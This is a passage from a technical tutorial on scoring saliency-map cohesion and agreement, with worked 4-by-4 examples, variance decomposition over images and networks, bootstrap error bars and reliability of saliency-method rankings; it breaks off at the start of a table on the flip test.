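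In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed people Grad-CAM maps and asked whether each one matched the object in the picture. People said yes more often when nearly all of a map's scores were either high or low. They also accepted maps that spilled over the edge of the object more readily than maps that covered too little of it, so people do not always prefer the smallest box.

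### Four formulas

Write $S_{u,v}$ for the score in row $u$ and column $v$ of a map with $N$ pixels. For the bounding box, choose a threshold and keep the pixels that reach it. If these pixels run from row $u_{\min}$ to row $u_{\max}$ and from column $v_{\min}$ to column $v_{\max}$, the area is

$$B = (u_{\max} - u_{\min} + 1)(v_{\max} - v_{\min} + 1)$$

A single stray pixel can determine the area of the box. Suppose the pixels above the threshold fill a 20 by 20 block in the top left corner of a 224 by 224 map, so the area is 400 pixels. One more pixel above the threshold in the bottom right corner raises the area to 50,176. This makes the box a poor choice for plain gradient maps, which *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes as visually noisy. The box also doesn't show whether the pixels inside it are connected.

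The summed differences between neighbours are known as total variation:

$$\text{TV} = \sum_{u,v} \lvert S_{u+1,v} - S_{u,v} \rvert + \sum_{u,v} \lvert S_{u,v+1} - S_{u,v} \rvert$$

If every score is 0 or 1, total variation is the length of the outline around the bright regions, excluding any part along the image border. A bright square of 50 by 50 pixels has a total variation of 200 anywhere in the interior. Independent noise between 0 and 1 on a map of 224 by 224 pixels has a total variation of about 33,000. Doubling every score doubles the total, so maps need a common scale for comparison. A blank map has a total variation of zero, the best possible value.

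Total variation also penalizes sharp edges less than the word "smoothness" suggests. A row of pixels that climbs gradually from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, and so does a row that jumps from 0 to 1 in one step. The total increases when the values rise and fall repeatedly.

Moran's $I$ comes from spatial statistics and works much like a Pearson correlation between neighbouring pixels. Number the pixels from 1 to $N$, let $\bar S$ be the average score, and let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if pixels $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise:

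$$I = \frac{N}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(S_i - \bar S)(S_j - \bar S)}{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}$$

Positive values of Moran's $I$ mean that similar scores lie next to each other, and negative values mean that high scores tend to have low neighbours. If the scores are arranged at random, the expected value is $-1/(N-1)$, which is practically zero for a full-sized map. Like Pearson correlation, Moran's $I$ is unaffected by a map's brightness and contrast.

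Normalised entropy treats the map as a probability distribution over pixels:

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log N} \sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{S_i}{\sum_j S_j}$$

Entropy is 0 if one pixel has the whole score and 1 if all pixels have equal scores. Like Jensen-Shannon divergence, it can't be computed from negative scores. The formula doesn't use pixel positions, so shuffling a map's pixels doesn't change its entropy.

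### Four bright pixels on a 4 by 4 grid

Take a grid of 16 pixels, give four of them a score of 1 and the rest 0, and arrange the four either as a block in the middle or in the corners:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&1&0\\ 0&1&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The box around the central block has an area of 4, and the box around the corners has an area of 16. Total variation is 8 for both maps, because each pixel in the block and each corner pixel has two dark neighbours.

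For Moran's $I$, the average score is 0.25, so bright pixels deviate from it by 0.75 and dark ones by −0.25, and the squared deviations add up to 3. The grid has 24 pairs of pixels that share a side. A pair of bright pixels contributes $0.75^2 = 0.5625$, a mixed pair −0.1875 and a pair of dark pixels 0.0625. The central block has 4 bright pairs, 8 mixed and 12 dark, which sum to 1.5. The corners have no bright pairs, 8 mixed and 16 dark, which sum to −0.5. The formula counts every pair twice, so

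$$I_{\text{block}} = \frac{16}{48} \cdot \frac{3}{3} = 0.33, \qquad I_{\text{corners}} = \frac{16}{48} \cdot \frac{-1}{3} = -0.11$$

The table adds a third map, with the same 2 by 2 block pushed into the top left corner.

| Score | Central block | Four corners | Block in one corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding-box area | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Total variation | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Moran's $I$, side neighbours | 0.33 | −0.11 | 0.56 |
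| Moran's $I$, side and diagonal neighbours | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.43 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bounding box and Moran's $I$ distinguish the first two maps, but total variation and entropy do not. Entropy would be the same for both maps on a grid of any size. Total variation is the same here only because half the outline of each corner pixel lies on the image border and is not counted. Four separate pixels in the interior of a larger image would have a total variation of 16.

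The third column shows that position affects the scores, which matters for any comparison between images. Moving the same block from the centre to a corner halves its total variation and raises Moran's $I$ from 0.33 to 0.56, although the block is just as compact. The border has less effect on a large map with a small bright region, but objects that touch the edge of a photograph will still tend to get better scores than objects in the middle.

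The choice of neighbours matters as well. With diagonal neighbours included, the gap between the first two maps shrinks from 0.44 to 0.13.

### Thresholding and stretching

The bounding box requires a threshold, but Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, advise against computing Moran's $I$ on a thresholded map, because thresholding creates contiguous patches of zeros that artificially inflate the score. They built a language model whose units lie on a grid and trained it so that nearby units respond alike. They then used Moran's $I$, always on the full map, to measure whether units that respond more strongly to verbs or nouns form clusters.

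The 4 by 4 grid shows how large the effect can be. If the central block is raised to 2 and the surrounding pixels alternate between 0 and 1 like a chessboard, Moran's $I$ is 0.03. Setting everything below 2 to zero removes the chessboard and returns the score to 0.33. The effect requires a compact peak on a rough background, which many gradient maps have. It would not appear in pure noise, because the pixels left after thresholding would be scattered at random. The final ReLU in Grad-CAM probably raises Moran's $I$ in the same way.

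Leaving out the weak units altogether can have the opposite effect from setting them to zero. For an earlier model, Topoformer-BERT, Rathi and colleagues found a Moran's $I$ of 0.66 on the full map of verb and noun preferences, which indicates strong clustering. When they counted only islands of units with a statistically significant preference, about a tenth of the total, the result was −0.51, which indicates strong dispersion.

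Enlarging a coarse Grad-CAM grid to the size of the photograph distorts the score even more. If each pixel of the 4 by 4 example becomes a square of 16 by 16 identical pixels, Moran's $I$ rises from 0.33 to 0.97 for the central block and from −0.11 to 0.95 for the four corners. The two pixels in nearly every neighbouring pair now come from the same square, so the score mostly measures the enlargement. Moran's $I$ should therefore be computed on the original grid. A comparison between Grad-CAM and a pixel-level method will mostly reflect their difference in resolution.

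Some researchers read a high Moran's $I$ as a sign of quality. In *Fluoroformer*, Harary, Van Allen and Lotter (2024) trained networks to predict the survival of lung cancer patients from tissue slides, and mapped the attention weight each network gave to each patch of tissue. The network computes these weights as part of its prediction, unlike gradients. The researchers reasoned that neighbouring patches often contain similar tissue, so a robust map should vary smoothly.

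| Slides | Network that encodes the patches | Moran's $I$ | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescence | ResNet50 | 0.501 | 0.800 |
| Fluorescence | UNI | 0.407 | 0.807 |
| Standard stain | ResNet50 | 0.054 | 0.771 |
| Standard stain | UNI | 0.353 | 0.825 |

Accuracy here is concordance, the probability of ranking two patients correctly by risk. The most accurate of the four networks had only the third-smoothest maps, but the networks differ in accuracy by less than accuracy varies between test sets, so they are weak evidence for or against a link between accuracy and smoothness. The table shows that exchanging one component can change Moran's $I$ from 0.054 to 0.353 on the same slides.

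### Entropy and adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small image changes chosen to fool it. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which networks trained this way had gradients that people found easier to interpret, and gradient maps that were sparser and more concentrated. A cohesion score should therefore separate these networks from ordinary ones.

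Bok and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and four adversarially trained variants with the same architecture. The data came from brain scans of people looking at photographs. For each network, the researchers trained a linear model to take a brain scan and predict the list of numbers that the network computes for the photograph. They made the maps by occlusion rather than from gradients. They covered small patches of the photograph, from 3 to 65 pixels wide, and recorded how much the match between the predicted and actual numbers fell.

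The mean normalised entropy over 982 photographs and four people was 0.991 for standard CLIP and between 0.986 and 0.990 for the variants. CLIP had the highest mean for each of the four people, but by 0.005 at most. Bok and colleagues concluded that the overall spread of the scores does not distinguish the networks. The Gini index, a measure of inequality, was about 0.23 for CLIP and 0.23 to 0.28 for the variants.

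The variants' maps differed greatly from CLIP's. The most important 1 percent of pixels in a variant's map and in CLIP's had an average IoU of less than 0.1, and the mean Spearman correlations were between 0.25 and 0.43. In the examples where the maps differed most, CLIP's were diffuse and reached into the background, while the variants' concentrated on objects.

One reason entropy did not reflect this is its logarithm. A map of 224 by 224 pixels with its score spread evenly over half the image, and zero elsewhere, still has an entropy of 0.94. Another reason is that entropy depends on the background. Adding 1 to every pixel of the 4 by 4 example, so that the bright pixels score 2 and the dark ones 1, raises the entropy from 0.5 to 0.98 but leaves total variation and Moran's $I$ unchanged. Any map with a background slightly above zero will have an entropy close to the maximum.

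Entropy did distinguish the networks once Bok and colleagues coarsened the maps by replacing each block of pixels with its highest score. The entropy of the variants then fell, while that of CLIP stayed about the same. Averaging within blocks gave a similar contrast. Coarsening makes entropy depend on position because it combines neighbouring pixels, but the result also depends on where the blocks fall. When the example maps are coarsened to 2 by 2, the one with a bright block in one corner has an entropy of 0. The maps with a central bright block and with four bright corners both have an entropy of 1, since each has one bright pixel in every quadrant.

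### Smooth maps before training

A cohesion score can be high for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) adds a fixed rule to every layer of a network, modelled on the Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. One of the paper's networks classifies MNIST digits with ten fully connected layers, each laid out as a grid of 28 by 28 units, so each layer's outputs form an image. These images are activation maps, which show how strongly each unit responds, rather than saliency maps.

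The activation maps had a coherence of 0.95 before training and 0.92 after it, averaged over five networks. When Cohen and Gilmore applied the rule directly to the digits, without a network, the coherence was 1.00. They concluded that the coherence comes from the wiring and not from learning. On a related score, the share of a map's variation at low spatial frequencies, trained networks reached 0.96 with the rule and 0.09 without it.

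In the deeper layers, the activation maps of networks with different seeds correlated at 0.11 before training and 0.83 after. Training therefore produced most of the agreement between networks, but it left the cohesion within each map almost unchanged.

Cohen and Gilmore also examined saliency maps, using the absolute gradient of the correct class in a small convolutional network. They calculated the ratio of the average saliency per pixel on the digit to the average off it. Without the rule, this ratio fell from about 12 before training to 3 after it. With the rule, it rose from about 8 to 13. The ratio measures whether saliency falls on the object, which is not quite the same as compactness. Like the compactness score, it needs an untrained network as a baseline.

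### High cohesion, high agreement and no explanation

Neither sense of cohesion implies the other. If one network marks a 2 by 2 block in the top left of the 4 by 4 grid and another marks one in the bottom right, both maps have a box area of 4 and a Moran's $I$ of 0.56, but the Pearson correlation between them is −0.33. If ten networks all mark the four corners, their maps agree perfectly, but each has the largest possible box area.

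High scores for both cohesion and agreement between networks don't guarantee that a map explains a prediction either. Suppose every network highlights the same block in the centre of every image. Each map is compact and every pair of maps has a correlation of 1, but the map for a beagle is identical to the map for a school bus, so it explains nothing about either prediction. Neither a score computed from a single map nor agreement between networks on a single image can reveal this. Comparing maps of different images can, because they agree exactly as well as maps of the same image, and the chance-corrected agreement becomes zero divided by zero.

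## Spread per image and spread per network

A table of scores with one row per image and one column per network has two spreads, one across the images in each column and one across the networks in each row. Many papers report only one, as a number after a ± sign, and readers can easily mistake it for the other.

Re Depaolini and Hasson use ± for both the spread across networks and the spread across images. For DenseNet161, they report a prediction error of 7.48 ± 0.22, where 0.22 is the standard deviation over ten trained networks. They also report an agreement of 0.78 ± 0.20 between that architecture's Grad-CAM maps, where 0.20 is the standard deviation over 138 images. The 0.20 doesn't measure how much the agreement would change if they trained ten more networks.

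### Filling the table

A spatial cohesion score, such as bounding-box area or Moran's $I$, fills every cell of the table, but an agreement score needs at least two maps, so a single cell has none. Let $s_i(j,k)$ be the similarity between the maps that networks $j$ and $k$ produce for image $i$, under any of the similarity measures. With $n$ images and $M$ networks, the agreement $A_i$ for image $i$ is the usual mean of $s_i(j,k)$ over all pairs of networks. The agreement for network $j$ compares it with each of the other networks and averages over the images:

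$$B_j = \frac{1}{n(M-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{k \neq j} s_i(j,k)$$

Suppose that for one image the similarity is 0.9 between Networks 1 and 2, and 0.3 between each of them and Network 3. The image's agreement is 0.5. Networks 1 and 2 each score 0.6 and Network 3 scores 0.3, which shows that Network 3 agrees least with the others. The average of $A_i$ over all images always equals the average of $B_j$ over all networks, so the two versions differ only in their spread.

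The spread of $A_i$ shows whether the networks' maps agree more on some images than on others. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's study, the standard deviation of DenseNet161's agreement across images was 0.20 with Grad-CAM but only 0.03 with LIME. Some spread of this kind is systematic. For Barlow Twins and EfficientNetB3, the Grad-CAM maps agreed more on test images that people had rated as more authentic, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.25, respectively.

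The variance formulas below apply only to scores that each come from one map, such as cohesion scores. They don't apply when each cell holds an agreement score, calculated by averaging one network's similarity to the others on one image. Every pair of networks then contributes to two cells in the same row, so the cells aren't independent. With only two networks, both cells in a row contain the same number, and the spread over networks is zero however much the maps differ.

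One can also compute similarity down a column, between one network's maps of different images. Black and colleagues do this to compare different inputs with different models.

### Splitting the variance

Let $Y_{ij}$ be the score for image $i$ and network $j$. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, writes the standard model for such a table as

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The image effect $a_i$ is how far image $i$ scores above or below $\mu$ when averaged over networks, and the network effect $b_j$ is how far network $j$ scores above or below $\mu$ when averaged over images. The remainder $e_{ij}$ is the part of the score specific to image $i$ paired with network $j$, called the interaction. The variances of $a_i$, $b_j$ and $e_{ij}$ are $\sigma^2_{\text{img}}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{net}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{int}}$, respectively.

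To estimate them, start with three mean squares, which measure how much the row means differ, how much the column means differ, and how much is left in the cells after subtracting both:

$$\text{MS}_{\text{img}} = \frac{M}{n-1} \sum_i (\bar Y_{i\cdot} - \bar Y)^2, \qquad \text{MS}_{\text{net}} = \frac{n}{M-1} \sum_j (\bar Y_{\cdot j} - \bar Y)^2$$

$$\text{MS}_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{(n-1)(M-1)} \sum_{i,j} (Y_{ij} - \bar Y_{i\cdot} - \bar Y_{\cdot j} + \bar Y)^2$$

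The estimated variances are then

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{int}} = \text{MS}_{\text{int}}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{img}} = \frac{\text{MS}_{\text{img}} - \text{MS}_{\text{int}}}{M}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{net}} = \frac{\text{MS}_{\text{net}} - \text{MS}_{\text{int}}}{n}$$

The subtraction is necessary because the interaction doesn't average out completely. Even if all networks had the same long-run mean, their means over a few images would still differ by chance. The raw spreads also include the interaction. The variance within a column estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{img}} + \sigma^2_{\text{int}}$, and the variance within a row estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{net}} + \sigma^2_{\text{int}}$.

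With one observation per cell, the remainder usually mixes interaction with measurement error, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) notes about a similar table of essay scores. For saliency methods with no random component, such as the plain gradient, the whole remainder is interaction. With SmoothGrad, separating the method's own noise from the interaction requires at least two runs per cell.

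The subtraction can give a negative variance estimate, although a true variance cannot be negative. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) keeps negative estimates while solving for the other variances, then reports them as zero. The Python package *GeneralizIT* (2024) does these calculations, including for tables with more than two factors.

### Two tables with the same averages

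The cells below contain made-up cohesion scores for three images and three networks.

| First table | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Image 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Image 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

| Second table | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
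| Image 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Image 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The two tables have the same row means and column means, so readers of a paper that published only these averages could not tell the tables apart. The mean squares for images and networks are also the same in both tables. The row means deviate from 0.5 by 0.2, 0 and −0.2, so $\text{MS}_{\text{img}} = \frac{3}{2}(0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = 0.12$. The column means deviate by 0.1, 0 and −0.1, so $\text{MS}_{\text{net}} = \frac{3}{2}(0.01 + 0 + 0.01) = 0.03$.

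The two tables differ only in their remainders. In the first table, every cell equals its row mean plus its column mean minus the grand mean, so every remainder is zero. For Image 1 and Network 1, for example, $0.8 - 0.7 - 0.6 + 0.5 = 0$. In the second table, four cells have remainders of $\pm 0.2$, so $\text{MS}_{\text{int}} = 4 \times 0.04 / 4 = 0.04$.

| Estimated variance | First table | Second table |
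|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.12 / 3 = 0.04 | (0.12 − 0.04) / 3 = 0.027 |
| Networks | 0.03 / 3 = 0.01 | (0.03 − 0.04) / 3 = −0.003, reported as 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.04 |

In the first table, Network 1 scores 0.1 higher than Network 2 on every image, so subtracting 0.1 from Network 1's scores gives Network 2's. All three networks rank the images in the same order. In the second table, Network 1 gives its highest score to Image 2, while Network 2 gives Image 1 a score three times as high as Image 2's, so no fixed correction converts one network's scores into another's.

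The zero for networks in the second table means only that the data provide no evidence that one network scores higher than another across all images. Changing the network still changes an image's score, and by more than in the first table. The average variance within rows is 0.037 in the second table, compared with 0.01 in the first.

Even that conclusion is weak for such a small table. If the true variances were 0.01 for networks and 0.04 for the interaction, with normally distributed effects, about 40 percent of three-by-three tables would give a negative estimate of the network variance.

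Psychologists use the same variances to judge how reliable a test is, in a framework called generalizability theory. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models that grade learners' answers, distinguishes errors that change the order of the answers from errors that shift all the scores together. Applied to saliency scores, the reliability of a ranking of images by their average over $M$ networks is

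$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{img}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{img}} + \sigma^2_{\text{int}}/M}$$

In the first table, the reliability is 1 even with a single network. In the second, it is 0.40 with one network and 0.67 with three. If the scores themselves matter, for example because a rule rejects every map with a cohesion below 0.5, the denominator should also include $\sigma^2_{\text{net}}/M$. The reliability in the first table then falls to 0.80 with one network and 0.92 with three.

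### More images cannot replace more networks

A researcher who wants the average score for an architecture needs to know how far the average over $n$ images and $M$ networks is likely to be from the long-run value. For a full table, Owen's model gives the variance of the average as

$$\text{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{img}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{net}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{int}}}{nM}$$

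Adding images reduces the first and last terms but not the middle one. With the first table's variances, 1,000 images and three networks give $0.04/1000 + 0.01/3 = 0.00337$, and the standard error is the square root, 0.058. An infinite number of images would lower it only to 0.0577.

| Images | Networks | Maps | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.129 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.058 |
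| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 0.027 |

Taking 3,000 maps from 100 images and 30 networks gives less than half the standard error of taking them from 1,000 images and 3 networks, but requires training 27 more networks. The usual mistake is to treat the 3,000 maps as independent measurements. This would give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.05/3000} = 0.004$, which is about fourteen times too small for the 3-network design.

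Real measurements show the same effect. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, describe it in tests of language models, where if one prompt wording makes every test item easier, averaging over more items does not remove that shift. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that its measurement became more reliable when averaged over more prompt wrappers (the text around each item), but not when averaged over more items.

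The 36 wrappers in that study combined six versions of one factor with six of another. Treating them as separate draws gave a reliability of 0.629, but an analysis that accounted for how they were combined gave 0.257. Training networks with six seeds on each of six datasets would raise the same problem, because the 36 networks would cover only six datasets.

Three networks are also too few to estimate the variance between networks. Suppose the three column means in a very large table have a standard deviation of 0.1. If network effects are normally distributed, a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.05 to 0.63. The interval for the average score is about ±0.25, roughly twice the ±0.12 given by two standard errors. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested the safety of five language models and estimated a reliability of 0.251. Its 95 percent interval ran from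 0.000 to 0.879, nearly the whole possible range.

In other studies, the choice of images adds more uncertainty than the choice of seed. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared the internal activity of image networks with brain scans of people, using five seeds for each training method. In the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, the worst seed of the conventionally trained network still matched the brain better than the best seed of the untrained one. But the 95 percent interval for the difference, which accounted for the choice of images, ran from −0.014 to 0.004 and included zero. Results varied little between seeds, and the error bar over seeds left out the uncertainty from the images.

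The variance between networks counts as error only if the networks represent others that someone might have trained. If a hospital runs three particular networks and wants their average cohesion, no other networks matter. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* treats such a set as fixed and counts the interaction, divided by the number of models, as part of the quantity of interest instead of as error. For the hospital's three networks, 1,000 images are plenty, since the variances in the first table then give a standard error of 0.006.

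Li and Ni want researchers to decide whether to fix a setting or average over it before analysing the data. If the reported result names the setting, as in "two-shot accuracy", the setting is fixed and each version gets its own result. If the versions are interchangeable, the researcher averages over them. By this rule, the architecture is normally fixed and the seed is averaged over, since researchers report results for "ResNet50" but rarely for "ResNet50, seed 7".

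### Resampling images and networks

The bootstrap estimates a standard error without a formula. It draws a new dataset from the existing one with replacement, recomputes the average, repeats this many times, and takes the standard deviation of those averages. When the data is a table of images and networks, the analyst must choose what to draw.

Drawing single cells is wrong because it treats cells in the same row or column as unrelated. With 1,000 images and three networks, it would give the first table's variances a standard error of about 0.004. Netflix's table of customers and films has over 100 million ratings. Owen calculates that drawing single ratings from it would underestimate the variance due to customers by a factor of about 646 and the variance due to films by a factor of about 56,200.

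The pigeonhole bootstrap draws whole rows and whole columns separately and keeps the cells where they cross. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains how to count the cells in an experiment with participants and words. If a draw includes one participant twice and one word three times, that pair counts six times. Likewise, for saliency maps, the cell for an image drawn twice and a network drawn three times has a weight of six.

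McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exactly right here, even for the average of a full table. But the pigeonhole method usually errs by overestimating the variance, and *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) describes its estimate as mildly conservative. By Owen's calculation, the method counts the interaction variance about three times, which matters little when the image and network variances are much larger.

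That reassurance depends on having many rows and columns. With three networks, a draw contains all three only two times in nine, and one time in nine it contains the same network three times. On average, the bootstrap captures only two thirds of the variance between networks. For the example with 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 0.048 instead of 0.058, so the method is no longer conservative.

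*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) tested a corrected version of this bootstrap on brain data, with subjects and stimuli in place of networks and images. The corrected version gave accurate variances with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. Few studies of saliency maps train 20 networks. With three or five, reporting each network's average is more honest than summarizing them with an error bar.

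When a draw includes the same network twice, the agreement score must exclude that pair. Comparing the network's map with itself gives a perfect similarity, which would make the agreement too high.

An error bar should come with a statement of what varied. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* separates conclusions that hold for new measurements of the same subjects and stimuli from those that extend to new subjects, new stimuli or both. For saliency scores, a caption could read "mean 0.50, standard error 0.058, for new images and new seeds, from 1,000 images and three ResNet50 networks trained on the same data". If the networks are fixed, the caption should name them. It should also identify the number as either a standard deviation, which describes the spread regardless of study size, or a standard error, which shrinks as the study grows.

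### Ranking saliency methods image by image

The same kind of table can have saliency methods as its columns, all applied to a single network. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used one in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* to study scores for faithfulness, which is how accurately a map reflects what the network's output depends on. For such a score to help someone choose a saliency method, the same method should score best on most images.

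They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and computed maps for all 10,000 test images. They compared four saliency methods, including the plain gradient and gradient times input, with an edge detector that ignores the network. One test deletes pixels in descending order of score and averages the fall in the predicted class's probability. Another changes 100 pixels one at a time and correlates each pixel's score with the change in the output.

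Borrowing from psychological testing, Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a rater who puts the methods in order. They measured how well the raters agreed with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, for the deletion test with 100 pixels, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which nearly every image ranked low. The single-pixel test scored between 0.04 and 0.18.

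Details that should hardly matter had large effects. Replacing deleted pixels with random colours instead of the dataset's average colour lowered the best alpha from 0.48 to 0.22. Deleting the lowest-scoring pixels first reversed the ranking of the methods and put the edge detector among the best.

The confidence intervals for the averages over 10,000 images were so narrow that they were barely visible in the plots, although scores varied widely from image to image. The intervals describe only the average, whereas a user usually wants an explanation of one prediction. Alpha may be low because the score is unreliable, or because the methods are about equally good and there is little to rank. All the maps came from one network, so the intervals also don't account for the possibility that another method would score best on a retrained network.

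Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether different methods did well and badly on the same images. The average correlation between methods ranged from 0.47 to 0.67 for the deletion test, but only from 0.13 to 0.18 for the single-pixel test. The deletion correlations are probably higher partly because predictions for some images collapse easily, which gives every method a large drop.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, repeated both checks with a different score. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from the target class and two from other classes, and computed a saliency map for the target class. Their score, called precision, is the share of the positive saliency that falls on the two target-class photographs, so guessing would score 0.5. They compared eight methods on two architectures trained on ImageNet.

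| Alpha for precision | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Sports cars and tabby cats | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of Swiss mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |

By the 0.65 standard, the ranking of the methods is reliable across images for ResNet50 on two of the three sets and for VGG11 on none. The ranking also changes between architectures. On the ImageNet mosaics, LIME had the best average precision with ResNet50 but only the fifth best with VGG11. Most methods were tested on a single network per architecture, so it is unclear how much of that change comes from the architecture and how much from ordinary differences between training runs. One of the eight methods, B-cos, also needs a specially built network, so its maps explain a different network than the other methods' maps do.

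A high alpha does not guarantee a useful score. Sensitivity, another of their scores, had an alpha of 0.98 for ResNet50 on the dog mosaics. It is the positive saliency on the correct photographs divided by the sum of positive and negative saliency on those photographs. B-cos assigns almost no negative saliency, so its sensitivity is high whether or not it distinguishes the breeds. The ranking of methods can therefore be consistent across images just because the methods differ in how often they produce negative saliency.

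The methods mostly had low precision on different mosaics. With ResNet50 on cars and cats, the highest rank correlation between two methods' precision scores was 0.54, and most were close to zero. On the dog breeds, some methods did fail on the same mosaics, and Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ had a correlation close to 1. Their similar formulas can't fully explain this, because the same two methods had a correlation of only 0.54 on cars and cats. Fresz and colleagues suggest that some dog mosaics show a clear difference between the breeds and others show none, which makes them easy or hard for several methods.

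The variance in mosaic difficulty on cars and cats comes mainly from the interaction between image and method, so a large spread over images under one method doesn't show which images are hard to explain in general.

### Separating seeds from data

Networks can differ because of the seed or the training data, and a single spread over networks combines the two effects. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (Victor, 2026) measured them separately, on a benchmark that uses tabular data, not images. The benchmark has 13 coral samples, six of them from heated tanks, and the network's task is to recognise heat stress. Each sample has 90,579 measurements of genes, proteins, metabolites and microbes.

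Victor used gradient saliency to select the 1,300 highest-scoring measurements. Each measurement's score was the size of its derivatives after 20 rounds of training, averaged over the training samples. This averaging gives each network one selection for the whole dataset, so there are no rows to compare. A stability index measured the overlap between selections, with 0 for random selection and 1 for identical selections. The t-test in the table uses no network and selects the measurements whose averages differ most clearly between stressed and unstressed samples.

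| Selection method | Different seeds, same data | Different data folds, same seed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
| t-test | 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.73 |

When the seed changed, saliency selected an almost entirely different set of measurements. When the seed stayed the same and the training samples changed, the selected sets overlapped more, so Victor concludes that the random starting weights determine most of the ranking. An earlier version of the paper reported that proteins dominated genes in the saliency scores. The November 2026 version withdraws that result as evidence about biology.

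The comparison between seeds and data is uneven because a new seed replaces all the starting weights, while each fold leaves out only one of the 13 samples, so any two training sets share 11 of their 12 samples. A larger change in the data would probably have lowered the saliency overlap between folds. When Victor computed the saliency, the networks had also trained for only 20 steps at a low learning rate, and their weights had barely changed. Image classifiers train for far longer, so the near-zero stability may not hold for them.

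Accuracy barely depended on which measurements the networks used. Victor measured it as the probability that a network scores a stressed sample higher than an unstressed one. It was 0.904 with the measurements that saliency selected and 0.902 with an equal number chosen at random. With the saliency-selected measurements, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.070 across seeds and 0.054 across ways of dividing the data. Each seed produced a different explanation, but accuracy alone would not have revealed this and would have made seed and data seem about equally important.

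## Variation across images when the network is fixed

Within one column of the image-by-network table, saliency maps can vary for good reasons or bad ones. Maps of unrelated photographs should differ, since a dog may sit in the corner of one and the middle of another. Maps of one photograph before and after a slight change in brightness should be nearly identical if the change doesn't affect how the network classifies it. If altering a photograph changes the network's prediction from "flamingo" to "ibis", the map should usually change too. A single measure of spread across images mixes these cases, and so does the image term in a variance decomposition.

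### Invariance, equivariance and the flip test

A network is invariant to a transformation $g$ if applying $g$ to the image doesn't change its scores, so that $f_c(gx) = f_c(x)$. How its saliency map should respond depends on the transformation. Changing the brightness doesn't move the object, so the map should stay the same, $S(gx) = S(x)$, which is also invariance. Mirroring the image moves the object to the other side, so the map should be mirrored too, $S(gx) = g\,S(x)$, which is equivariance. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) measure how nearly a map meets each condition by the cosine similarity between the two sides of its equation, averaged over a set of transformations.

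The test for a left-right flip compares the original map with the map of the flipped image, after flipping that second map back. For example, the original map of a row of four pixels might be (5, 2, 1, 0).

| Behaviour of the map | Map of the flipped image | Flipped back | Correlation without flipping back | Correlation after flipping back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
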